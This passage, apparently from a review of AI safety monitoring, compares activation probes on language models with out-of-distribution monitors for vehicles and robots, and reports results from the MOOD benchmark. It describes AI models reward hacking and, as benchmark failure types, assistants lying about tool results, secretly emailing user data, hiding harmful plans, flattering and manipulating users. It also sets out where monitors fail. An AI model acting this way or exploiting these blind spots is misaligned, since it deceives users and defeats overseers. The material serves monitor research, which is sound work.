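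Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average instead of a window. At each token, the new average is half the token's score plus half the previous average, and the final score is the highest average reached. With the raw scores from the example, the average climbs from −1 to 4.99 over the ten harmful tokens. The probe has to store only one number, but it reacts strongly to single tokens. One stray token at 5 among tokens at −1 raises the moving average to 2, whereas the mean of a ten-token window would be only −0.4. Even so, the moving average made a large difference. With the same weights as the mean probe, the probe performed better than a separate model that needed 2% of the main model's computation, though not as well as one that needed 9%.

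Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and found that the design mattered much more than the starting point. Switching from the mean linear probe to the best design reduced their weighted error more than 13 times as much as picking the best starting point typically did.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The probes of Kramár and colleagues, like those in the 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, read only the user's prompt. But a user can disguise a prompt's purpose, for example by scattering a harmful question across pieces of code and asking the model to put it together. The question may become recognisable only once the model starts to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore built a probe that continues scoring during the reply, so the service can stop the model partway through.

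This creates a problem for training, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges might share a harmless opening, after which one gives instructions for a weapon and the other stays harmless. The first is labelled 1 and the second 0. If p had to match the exchange's label at every token, training would push it towards 0.5 throughout the opening, where the right answer is 0.

The developers solved this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the average score of the latest 16 tokens. A token with z_t = 5 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z_t = −1. Giving the shared opening a low score in both exchanges adds almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe gives the later weapon instructions a high score. In an exchange that stays harmless, any stretch with high scores dominates the loss. The developers wanted this because, in use,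 a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks in tests on stored jailbreaks, and the two together worked best.

### Why a probe costs little

Because the activations already exist, a probe adds only the multiplications and additions that turn them into a score. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe on a single layer with larger guard models and estimated that the probe needed about one-millionth of the computation.

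These estimates assume that the activations are already available, as they are for the company that runs the model. A customer who receives only the text would have to run their own model to obtain any activations. Some designs also need extra computation from the main model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a probe that adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the prompt seeks harmful biological information, and reads the activation of the last token. They estimated that this probe needs about 3% as much computation as the main model, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe, but both figures are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

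Training a probe can be more expensive than using it. The activations from a large set of million-token prompts do not fit into the memory of the chips that train the probe, and Kramár and colleagues found that including such prompts made training 22 times as expensive. They therefore put much effort into rules that work on long texts after training on short ones.

A probe is often only the first stage of a system, and a classifier that uses more computation then checks the suspicious cases. Anthropic estimates that its current system of this kind adds about 1% to the computation required. Its previous system, which used separate language models to check everything, added 23.7%.

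### What developers use probes for

So far, probes on language models have mainly been used to detect misuse. Anthropic, like Google, uses them to detect cyber misuse, and introduced a set of probes for this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who announced them, wrote that the company might also block malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research. The probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues is meant to detect misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the probe scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the replies.

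The probes of McKenzie and colleagues have a broader target: high-stakes conversations. A conversation about a medical emergency is high-stakes even if the user means no harm, so it may be more appropriate to examine it closely than to refuse. On test conversations very different from the synthetic training texts, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved performance further.

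Other probes monitor the model rather than the user. The interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three open-weight models on three common benchmarks and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Those figures include runs in which the model copied a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

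Goodfire's researchers first looked for a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. They used simple synthetic examples of code and took the difference between the average activations of two groups, which is similar to a linear probe without the correction for covariance. Because this direction might reflect some accidental feature of the examples, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a network that cheated at a task by hiding information in an image. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction probably has to do with cheating in general. This shows that the model's activations differ in a consistent way, which is a weaker claim than the title's suggestion that the model is aware of cheating.

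Goodfire also reports that its probes found hacks that a language model missed when reading the monitored model's written reasoning. *Breaking Bad* (2026) points out that these probes learn from examples of hacking itself, and looks instead for an internal state that comes before the hack. Detecting that state could leave time to intervene. Researchers have also begun to use probes during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests a probe based on the designs of Kramár and colleagues as one of two monitors for discouraging hacks.

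Probes can also detect flaws in work that a model reviews. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares two ways of using five language models to find security flaws in code. When asked directly for a yes or no, the models were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Probes on the same models' activations were right 72% to 77% of the time. The probes had the advantage of training on similar code, but the result shows that activations can contain useful information that is missing from the model's answer. Probes can also target deception, though reliable examples of it are harder to obtain.

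### Two traditions compared

The two traditions overlap, since robot monitors such as SAFE also learn from labelled examples. But most of the vehicle monitors differ from most probes in ways that affect how far the monitors' results apply to probes.

One difference is in what counts as an error. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed limit, anyone who looks at the sign will agree that the label is wrong. Harm is more often a matter of judgement. McKenzie and colleagues call their category of high-stakes conversations fuzzy and subjective. They used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test texts, so a good result may partly mean that the probe has learned GPT-4o's opinions. People who labelled some of the same texts mostly agreed with GPT-4o but did not always agree with each other.

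Sometimes the text does not show whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for the classifiers that protect its Claude Fable 5 model. One group covers work such as breaking into a system to test its defences, which is legitimate if the owner has given permission and a crime if not. If an authorised tester and a criminal send exactly the same text, the model computes essentially the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. The developer has to find out who the user is another way, or accept that the monitor will treat both alike.

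Another difference is that a user whose request triggers an alarm can rephrase it and try again, whereas fog does not change in response to a car's monitor. Test results on a fixed set of attacks may therefore be too optimistic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, because the people who wrote their test attacks were trying to defeat other classifiers and did not know about the probes.

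Language models also change often, and a probe's weights apply only to the model it was trained on. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activation vectors have the same length. The probes did no better than chance, because the same position in the two models' vectors does not have the same meaning. Small technical changes are less of a problem. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the numerical precision of the model's calculations, or the number of prompts it processed together, never altered a probe's accuracy on prompts by more than half a percentage point.

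Bakker and Louizos propose a way to reuse probes across models. They run a few hundred fixed texts, called anchors, through each model. They then describe each new text by a list of the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor in every model. When probes trained on these angles were moved to another model, they kept on average at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded chance. But some probes transferred poorly. One that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. A developer who reuses a probe this way still needs labelled examples from the new model to find out whether it works.

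| | Typical vehicle monitor | Typical probe on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Normal examples only | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless texts |
| What raises an alarm | Any activation far from the normal ones | An activation that resembles those of the harmful examples |
| Input | One image at a time | A text that grows token by token, from a few words to a million tokens |
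| What counts as an error | A label that is objectively wrong | Harm, on which people may disagree and which may depend on who is asking |
| Source of difficult inputs | Weather, new objects, changes of camera | The same variety of topics and styles, plus users who adapt to the monitor |
| Monitored network | Usually fixed once the monitor is built | Often updated or replaced, after which the probe needs testing or retraining |

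## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

A distribution monitor can warn of errors only if unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations and unusual activations tend to accompany wrong outputs. Neither connection is reliable, and researchers disagree about whether a monitor should detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs.

### Outside the ODD, OOD and OMS

For a network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands, Dario and colleagues define the ODD mainly by the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, approach at a vertical angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and roll by no more than 10 degrees. The runway must also be fully visible, with distinctive markings, in clear daylight. An image from four nautical miles away is outside the ODD even if the network finds the runway in it.

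An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways researchers obtain such inputs for tests. They use images of classes absent from the network's training data, change the appearance of ordinary images (for example with blur), or make tiny changes designed to cause errors (adversarial attacks).

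OMS depends on the network itself. If f(x) is the network's output for the input x and Ω(x) is the correct output, the model's scope is the set

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and every input outside this set is OMS.

Suppose all the training images show runways surrounded by grass.

| Image | Within the ODD? | In-distribution? | Within the model's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, two miles away, network finds the runway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
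| Grass, two miles away, network marks a road instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desert, two miles away, network finds the runway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Desert, two miles away, network marks a road instead | Yes | No | No |
| Grass, four miles away, network finds the runway | No | Depends on the distances in the training data | Yes |

The last row is a realistic case. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training images for runway detection and found that only 64% met their limits on position and attitude. They removed the rest before training.

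The ODD is written down and the model's scope is defined exactly, but the boundary of the training distribution is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became OOD. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether a new combination of familiar features is OOD if the model still performs well. For example, the training images might show one runway by day and at dusk but another only by day, so it is unclear whether an image of the second runway at dusk is OOD.

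### What does an activation monitor detect?

Dario and colleagues argue that box monitors and Mahalanobis distances, which engineers usually present as OOD detectors, are OMS monitors. An activation depends on both the input and how the network processes it, so a monitor that finds an unusual activation cannot distinguish a strange image from an ordinary one that the network has misread. They reserve the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input itself, such as its brightness, or on accompanying data. They also want researchers to test every activation monitor against the network's errors.

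The 2022 paper by Guérin and colleagues, which shares three authors with this one, instead treats OOD and OMS as ways of evaluating a monitor, not types of monitor. Researchers can evaluate the same box monitor as an OOD detector by counting the strange images it flags, or as an OMS detector by counting the wrong outputs it flags.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that activations can reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis monitor separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced similar activations.

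Li and colleagues found that monitoring improves only slowly as networks get larger and learn more distinctions. To estimate how well the best possible monitor could do, they trained a classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas distribution monitors train only on familiar ones. On a difficult set of new classes, the classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC even with the largest network they tested. Mahalanobis distance did worse because it also counts directions that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but those directions differed between unfamiliar datasets, so an engineer could not choose them in advance.

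The dogs are a problem for both the OMS label and the OOD label. The network has no class for dogs, so it misclassifies every one, but the monitor rarely flags them. Testing is therefore needed to find out what a distribution monitor's alarms mean, whichever label it has.

### Why a perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for detecting errors. It is an imperfect one because networks often handle unusual inputs correctly, and a monitor that rejects these inputs discards good outputs. Networks also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data, and an OOD detector that works as intended does not flag those mistakes.

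To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every unusual image and no ordinary one. They didn't need to build a monitor because they knew which dataset each image came from. They combined each of three datasets of ordinary images with nine datasets of unusual ones: three with new classes, three with changes to brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with adversarial attacks. Running the 27 combinations on two network architectures gave 54 tests.

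In tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on ordinary images. Its detection rate was even lower on altered and attacked images, where it also flagged many images that the network had classified correctly. This cannot happen with images from new classes, because the network has no correct answer to give for them.

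These results depend on how common the unusual images are. The table uses the accuracies from the brightness example to show why. On 10,000 ordinary photographs, 93.7% accuracy means 630 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses all of them. The other figures in the table come from adding different numbers of unusual photographs to these 10,000.

| Unusual photographs added | Errors on them | Share of all errors flagged | Share of flagged photographs misclassified |
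|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 of new classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 1,000 of new classes | 1,000 | 61% | 100% |
| 100 of new classes | 100 | 14% | 100% |
| 10,000 much brighter (55.2% accuracy) | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |

A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images makes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection look better at catching errors than it is when unusual images are rare. If only one image in a hundred is unusual, most errors occur on ordinary images, which an OOD detector is not designed to flag.

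Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on the 54 tests: the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, a Mahalanobis monitor and four that use the network's output scores. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unusual images or errors. For example, the box monitor had the highest recall for errors, but not for unusual images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could easily miss the one that best detects errors.

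The goal of detecting errors also affects how to build a monitor. A network usually misclassifies a few of its own training images, and these often have outlying activations that stretch the monitor's box. When Guérin and colleagues built the box monitor without these images, its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision fell very slightly. The gain was small but consistent across the tests, and it supports the practice of storing only correctly classified images.

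Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be useful in itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes using OOD alarms to trigger retraining and a revision of the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe), including its ODD. Even an alarm on a correctly handled image helps with this, because engineers learn from it that conditions have moved beyond those they tested.

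### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues compared checks for all three targets on the runway task. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, marked anything else, or drew a rectangle whose overlap with the true one was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

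The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor was a box monitor on the detector's last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

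The researchers used three measures, which for n images are

safety gain = (wrong outputs that the monitor flags) / n,

residual hazard = (wrong outputs that it accepts) / n,

availability cost = (correct outputs that it flags) / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. Safety gain is measured over all images, while the detection rate is measured only over images with wrong outputs. With an error rate of 0.202, a safety gain of 0.046 means a detection rate of 23%. The last column below is calculated from the others.

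| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms with a wrong output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Of the images outside the permitted ranges, 22% produced a wrong output, as did 21% of those with an unusual appearance, barely more than the 20% for all images. The activation monitor was clearly better than chance but missed four out of five errors.

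Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But much of that gain comes from raising more alarms. Together the monitors flagged 41% of the images and 48% of the errors, while flagging 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. However, availability cost is a harsh measure of the ODD monitor because it penalises alarms on correct outputs outside the ODD, where the system is not supposed to operate.

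The OOD monitor caught errors much better when the researchers corrupted the test images, but it also flagged many images that the detector got right. In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, yet the OOD monitor flagged 95% of all images, for a safety gain of 0.281 and an availability cost of 0.666. The activation monitor had a much lower availability cost, 0.090, but a safety gain of only 0.080.

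The activation monitor performed poorly on images with heavy noise. The detector was wrong on 82% of these images, and the monitor flagged 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones. This is probably because the monitor examines the activations behind each rectangle the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first, then using the activation monitor for finer distinctions. They also conclude that all these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

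Changes of similar strength can also affect a robot very differently. In Mahato and Ren's *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a black rectangle over part of the camera image cut a robot policy's success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. Rescaling the colours caused no failures in 100 attempts, though this figure needs caution because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images. The contrast would make sense if the robot needs to see an object's position more than its exact colour. Distance from normal activations is therefore a modest guide to failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.61 to 0.78 for Mahalanobis monitors in tests of robot policies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that the monitor accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

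### Fewer errors at the price of fewer outputs

Even a poor predictor of errors may be worth using if a system can tolerate rejecting some outputs. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, measured this trade-off for networks that classify each pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. For each pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's class scores and the typical scores for the predicted class, and rejected the pixel if the distance was too large. This version needs only the output scores, not the inner layers.

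Lowering the threshold reduces the acceptance rate, the share of pixels that the monitor lets through, and should also reduce the risk. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as

risk = 1 − (pixels correctly assigned to a class) / (pixels that the network or the labels assign to it),

averaged over classes. As an example of a safety requirement, they asked for a risk of at most 15% with at least half the pixels accepted. They tested three networks, all trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. The table gives the acceptance rate of each at 15% risk.

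| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes, new images | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation images | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On new Cityscapes images, the networks had a risk of 18% to 20% before any rejection, and rejecting less than 2% of the pixels was enough to reach 15%. On the American images, the risk started at 43% or more, and almost no pixels remained by the time it fell to 15%. The monitor did worse on the American images partly because the distance was a worse guide to errors there. For the large DeepLab network, its AUROC for separating wrong pixels from right ones fell from 0.88 on Cityscapes to 0.73 on the American images. In several cases a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk, because the monitor was removing correct pixels.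 These are best-case figures, since the researchers varied the threshold over each image's own range of distances, which a car could not do while driving.

Henriksson and colleagues call a dataset in-distribution for a network if some threshold meets the requirement. By that definition, the KITTI-360 validation images are in-distribution for two of the networks and OOD for the third. This removes the vagueness about where the training distribution ends, but "OOD" then describes a network's performance on a whole dataset, which is much closer to OMS than to the usual meaning. The KITTI-360 result also shows the danger of rejecting images merely because they come from another dataset. The range monitor of Hashemi and colleagues flagged all 100 images from the related KITTI dataset, yet two of the three networks in Henriksson's study gave mostly usable results on KITTI-360.

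### Does the argument hold for language models?

A request for a love poem is outside the ODD of a bank's customer-service chatbot, though the poem may be excellent. A question about mortgages in a language missing from the monitor's examples is OOD, though the answer may be right. An everyday question about opening hours is OMS if the chatbot gets the hours wrong.

The meaning of "unfamiliar" is even less clear for text than for images. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so the designer of a distribution monitor has to choose a much smaller set of normal examples. Text far from those examples may still be familiar to the model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues built a monitor with a Mahalanobis score that flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

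Models can also answer correctly outside a system's intended subject. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) examines systems that answer questions using a fixed collection of documents. Their answers to questions outside the collection's subject were less relevant than their other answers, but not significantly less correct. An alarm on such a question might be justified because the system was not built for it, but not because the answer is likely to be false.

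Unfamiliarity can still cause errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that models became less accurate when details of simple tasks were changed, for example when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign in a question about prices. As with images, an unfamiliar input can make a wrong output more likely without guaranteeing one.

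Wrong outputs on ordinary inputs are a more serious safety problem than correct outputs on unfamiliar ones. The model tested in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gave harmful answers to many mildly worded requests that it refused when they were worded bluntly, and mild wording is hardly unusual. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used summaries of how activations change from layer to layer to measure how far toxic messages lay from a reference set of non-toxic ones. The AUROC was 0.457 on one dataset and 0.444 on another, so the toxic messages tended to look slightly more normal than the non-toxic ones.

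Guérin and colleagues' advice to test monitors against errors therefore applies to language models too, but it is harder to follow. Their definition needs a function Ω that gives the correct output, and even for runways someone has to choose what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues would have counted fewer errors if they had accepted a looser match between rectangles. For text, the same output can be correct or wrong depending on that choice. If a model summarises a report and adds a true fact that the report does not contain, the summary is accurate about the world but unfaithful to its source.

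*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used one dataset that counts such additions as hallucinations, and others that judge answers by whether they are factually correct or whether the model declines to describe something that does not exist. The study tested 46 measures of uncertainty, including Mahalanobis distances, on three models. The measures were often only weakly linked to hallucination, and the link varied widely with the task and the model. A monitor that detects errors under one norm may therefore be of little use under another.

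The definition also assumes that each input has only one output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. OMS then describes a particular reply, and a monitor that uses only the prompt can at best estimate the chance of a bad reply.

In misuse detection, a harmful request is not in itself an error by the model. If the model refuses, its output is correct, and an alarm is false by the OMS standard. A developer may still want the alarm, for example to identify a persistent attacker. But if the aim is to stop harmful answers, the monitor should be judged by how many harmful requests it catches among those the model would have answered. A monitor with a high detection rate on harmful prompts in general may mostly be catching requests that the model would have refused anyway.

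## What happens when a distribution monitor is run on a language model?

A distribution monitor can help a guard model detect kinds of harm that were not in its training data, but it also flags a lot of harmless text. The broadest test so far is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in May 2026. Adding a Mahalanobis distance to a guard model's score raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%. The same monitor flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili.

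### Failures kept out of the training data

To find out whether a monitor can detect unforeseen failures, researchers need failures that it has never seen. These are hard to find for published guard models, because their developers trained them on large collections of known harms. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of exchanges with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of this set and used them only for testing:

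- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant lies about a tool. In one example, a request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool use:** a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
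- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security flaw.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a hidden harmful plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the first four sets, the prompts themselves are unlike the training prompts. The last three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies.

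The researchers used a language model to check the training and test data for each failure's defining feature. It found the feature in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and in at most 7.8% of the training conversations, where most of the matches were false positives. The failures are unfamiliar only in that the monitors' safety training left them out. The underlying models' pretraining text probably included flattery and insecure code.

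Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22 conversations.

### Adding distance to the guard's score

The main results use a guard built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The distance monitor takes the guard's last-layer activation for the last token and measures how far it is from those of safe training conversations. It therefore needs white-box access to the guard, but not to the assistant that wrote the replies.

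The two scores have very different scales, since distances typically range from 50 to 100 and guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues combined them in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance.

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. They made this choice without examples of the seven failures, unlike the tuning that gave Lee and colleagues their best results on images.

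A weighted sum can fail to raise an alarm even when one score is high, because a guard that is confidently wrong can cancel out a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 9. A conversation with a guard score of 2 and a distance of 75 scores 9.5 and raises an alarm. One with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 100 is more unusual but scores only 7, so it raises no alarm.

The researchers also tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, using a model trained on the safe conversations. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate.

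| Test set | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + perplexity | Guard + both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
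| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which are much easier to detect. The last row, calculated from the others, excludes them. Without them, the detection rate is lower, but the benefit from the added scores is slightly larger.

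An ensemble of five guards did worse than a single guard. The researchers trained the five guards and used the highest score, expecting the scores to differ on unfamiliar text. The scores were so similar that the average detection rate was only 37.1%.

Adding the Mahalanobis distance at a 1% false alarm rate on familiar text improves detection about as much as loosening the guard's threshold to 2%. The guard alone detected 44.1% at 2%, while the guard and the distance together detected 44.8% at 1% in the paper's main results and 43.1% in its comparison of thresholds. The distance helped more at the looser threshold, raising detection from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2% but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. These figures are rough, because 0.5% of the safe conversations is only 11 of them.

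Feng and colleagues emphasise that adding these scores can help more than a much larger guard. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores detected 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% detected by a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. The pattern was less clear for Gemma. At 27 billion parameters, adding both scores raised detection only from 40.4% to 40.8%, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the larger model.

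### Why it missed deceptive tool use and insecure code

No method detected more than 14.7% of the conversations in either tool set or the insecure code set. That result came from a language model prompted to rate how well each conversation followed a set of principles. A monitor that flagged conversations at random would detect 1%. The guard alone detected less than 1% of the conversations with missing tools or insecure code, so it usually scored these failures as safer than the riskiest-looking harmless conversations.

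Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that its training did not require. The guard had to learn only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. The researchers plotted the largest Qwen guard's activations along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and so did sycophantic and controlling replies. The distance of these replies from normal therefore added little information to the guard's score. Li and colleagues found the same problem with images of dogs and cats.

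This account does not fully explain the results for tools and code. Their activations lay well away from the line, so they should have been easy to detect. Adding the distance raised the large Qwen guard's detection rate for them by a large factor, but the rate started near zero. For insecure code it rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks. The weighted sum may be partly responsible, because very low guard scores for these conversations can outweigh their distance. The paper does not report how well the distance works alone, a result that would help settle the question.

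Activations from the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard, raised average detection only to 39.4%, compared with 44.8% for the guard's, so lost distinctions are not the whole problem. Training probably removes some useful distinctions but also a lot of variation in topic and style that has nothing to do with safety. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens, instead of reading the last one, lowered average detection by about as much, to 39.3%. The researchers compared six such combinations on the test sets and used the best, so the 44.8% may be slightly too high.

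Perplexity failed to detect lies about tools because such a lie may contain only a few surprising words, and averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect. A mean probe has the same problem. Flattery makes many words surprising, which may be why perplexity helped more with sycophancy.

### The cost in harmless text

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds the same.

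| Monitor | Average detection rate | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis monitor reacted far more strongly to a harmless change of language than to an assistant lying about a tool, and it flagged only 2.7% of those lies. Perplexity provided more than two-thirds of the monitor's gain in detection, with about a ninth of its false alarms on Swahili.

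Even a small share of such text would matter. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless traffic is as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili, and the rest resembles the training data. The overall false alarm rate would then be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4% ≈ 2.9%,

and about two-thirds of the false alarms would come from that 2% of the traffic.

### Can developers train the false alarms away?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms by adding harmless examples to the monitor's data. Adding twenty examples reduced the rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average detection, though the rate was still well above the intended 1%.

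But Swahili is a single, easily named type of text, and the researchers knew in advance what to add. In ordinary use, someone has to notice what a group of alarms has in common, confirm that the texts are harmless and collect examples. They then have to do the same for every other unfamiliar type of text, such as legal contracts in Welsh, chess notation or the output of a new programming tool. Some unfamiliar texts may have no obvious common feature, which would make it unclear what examples to add. Feng and colleagues tested only one addition, so it is unknown how well detection would work after hundreds.

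The formula for the distance shows both why a few examples can be enough and what they cost. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili ones lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 Swahili examples to 40,000 normal ones raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about

1 + (20 / 40,000) × 100² = 6.

The distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 to 100/√6, or about 41. But the monitor now divides every distance in that direction by √6, so the distance of a harmful conversation there also falls, from 10 to about 4.

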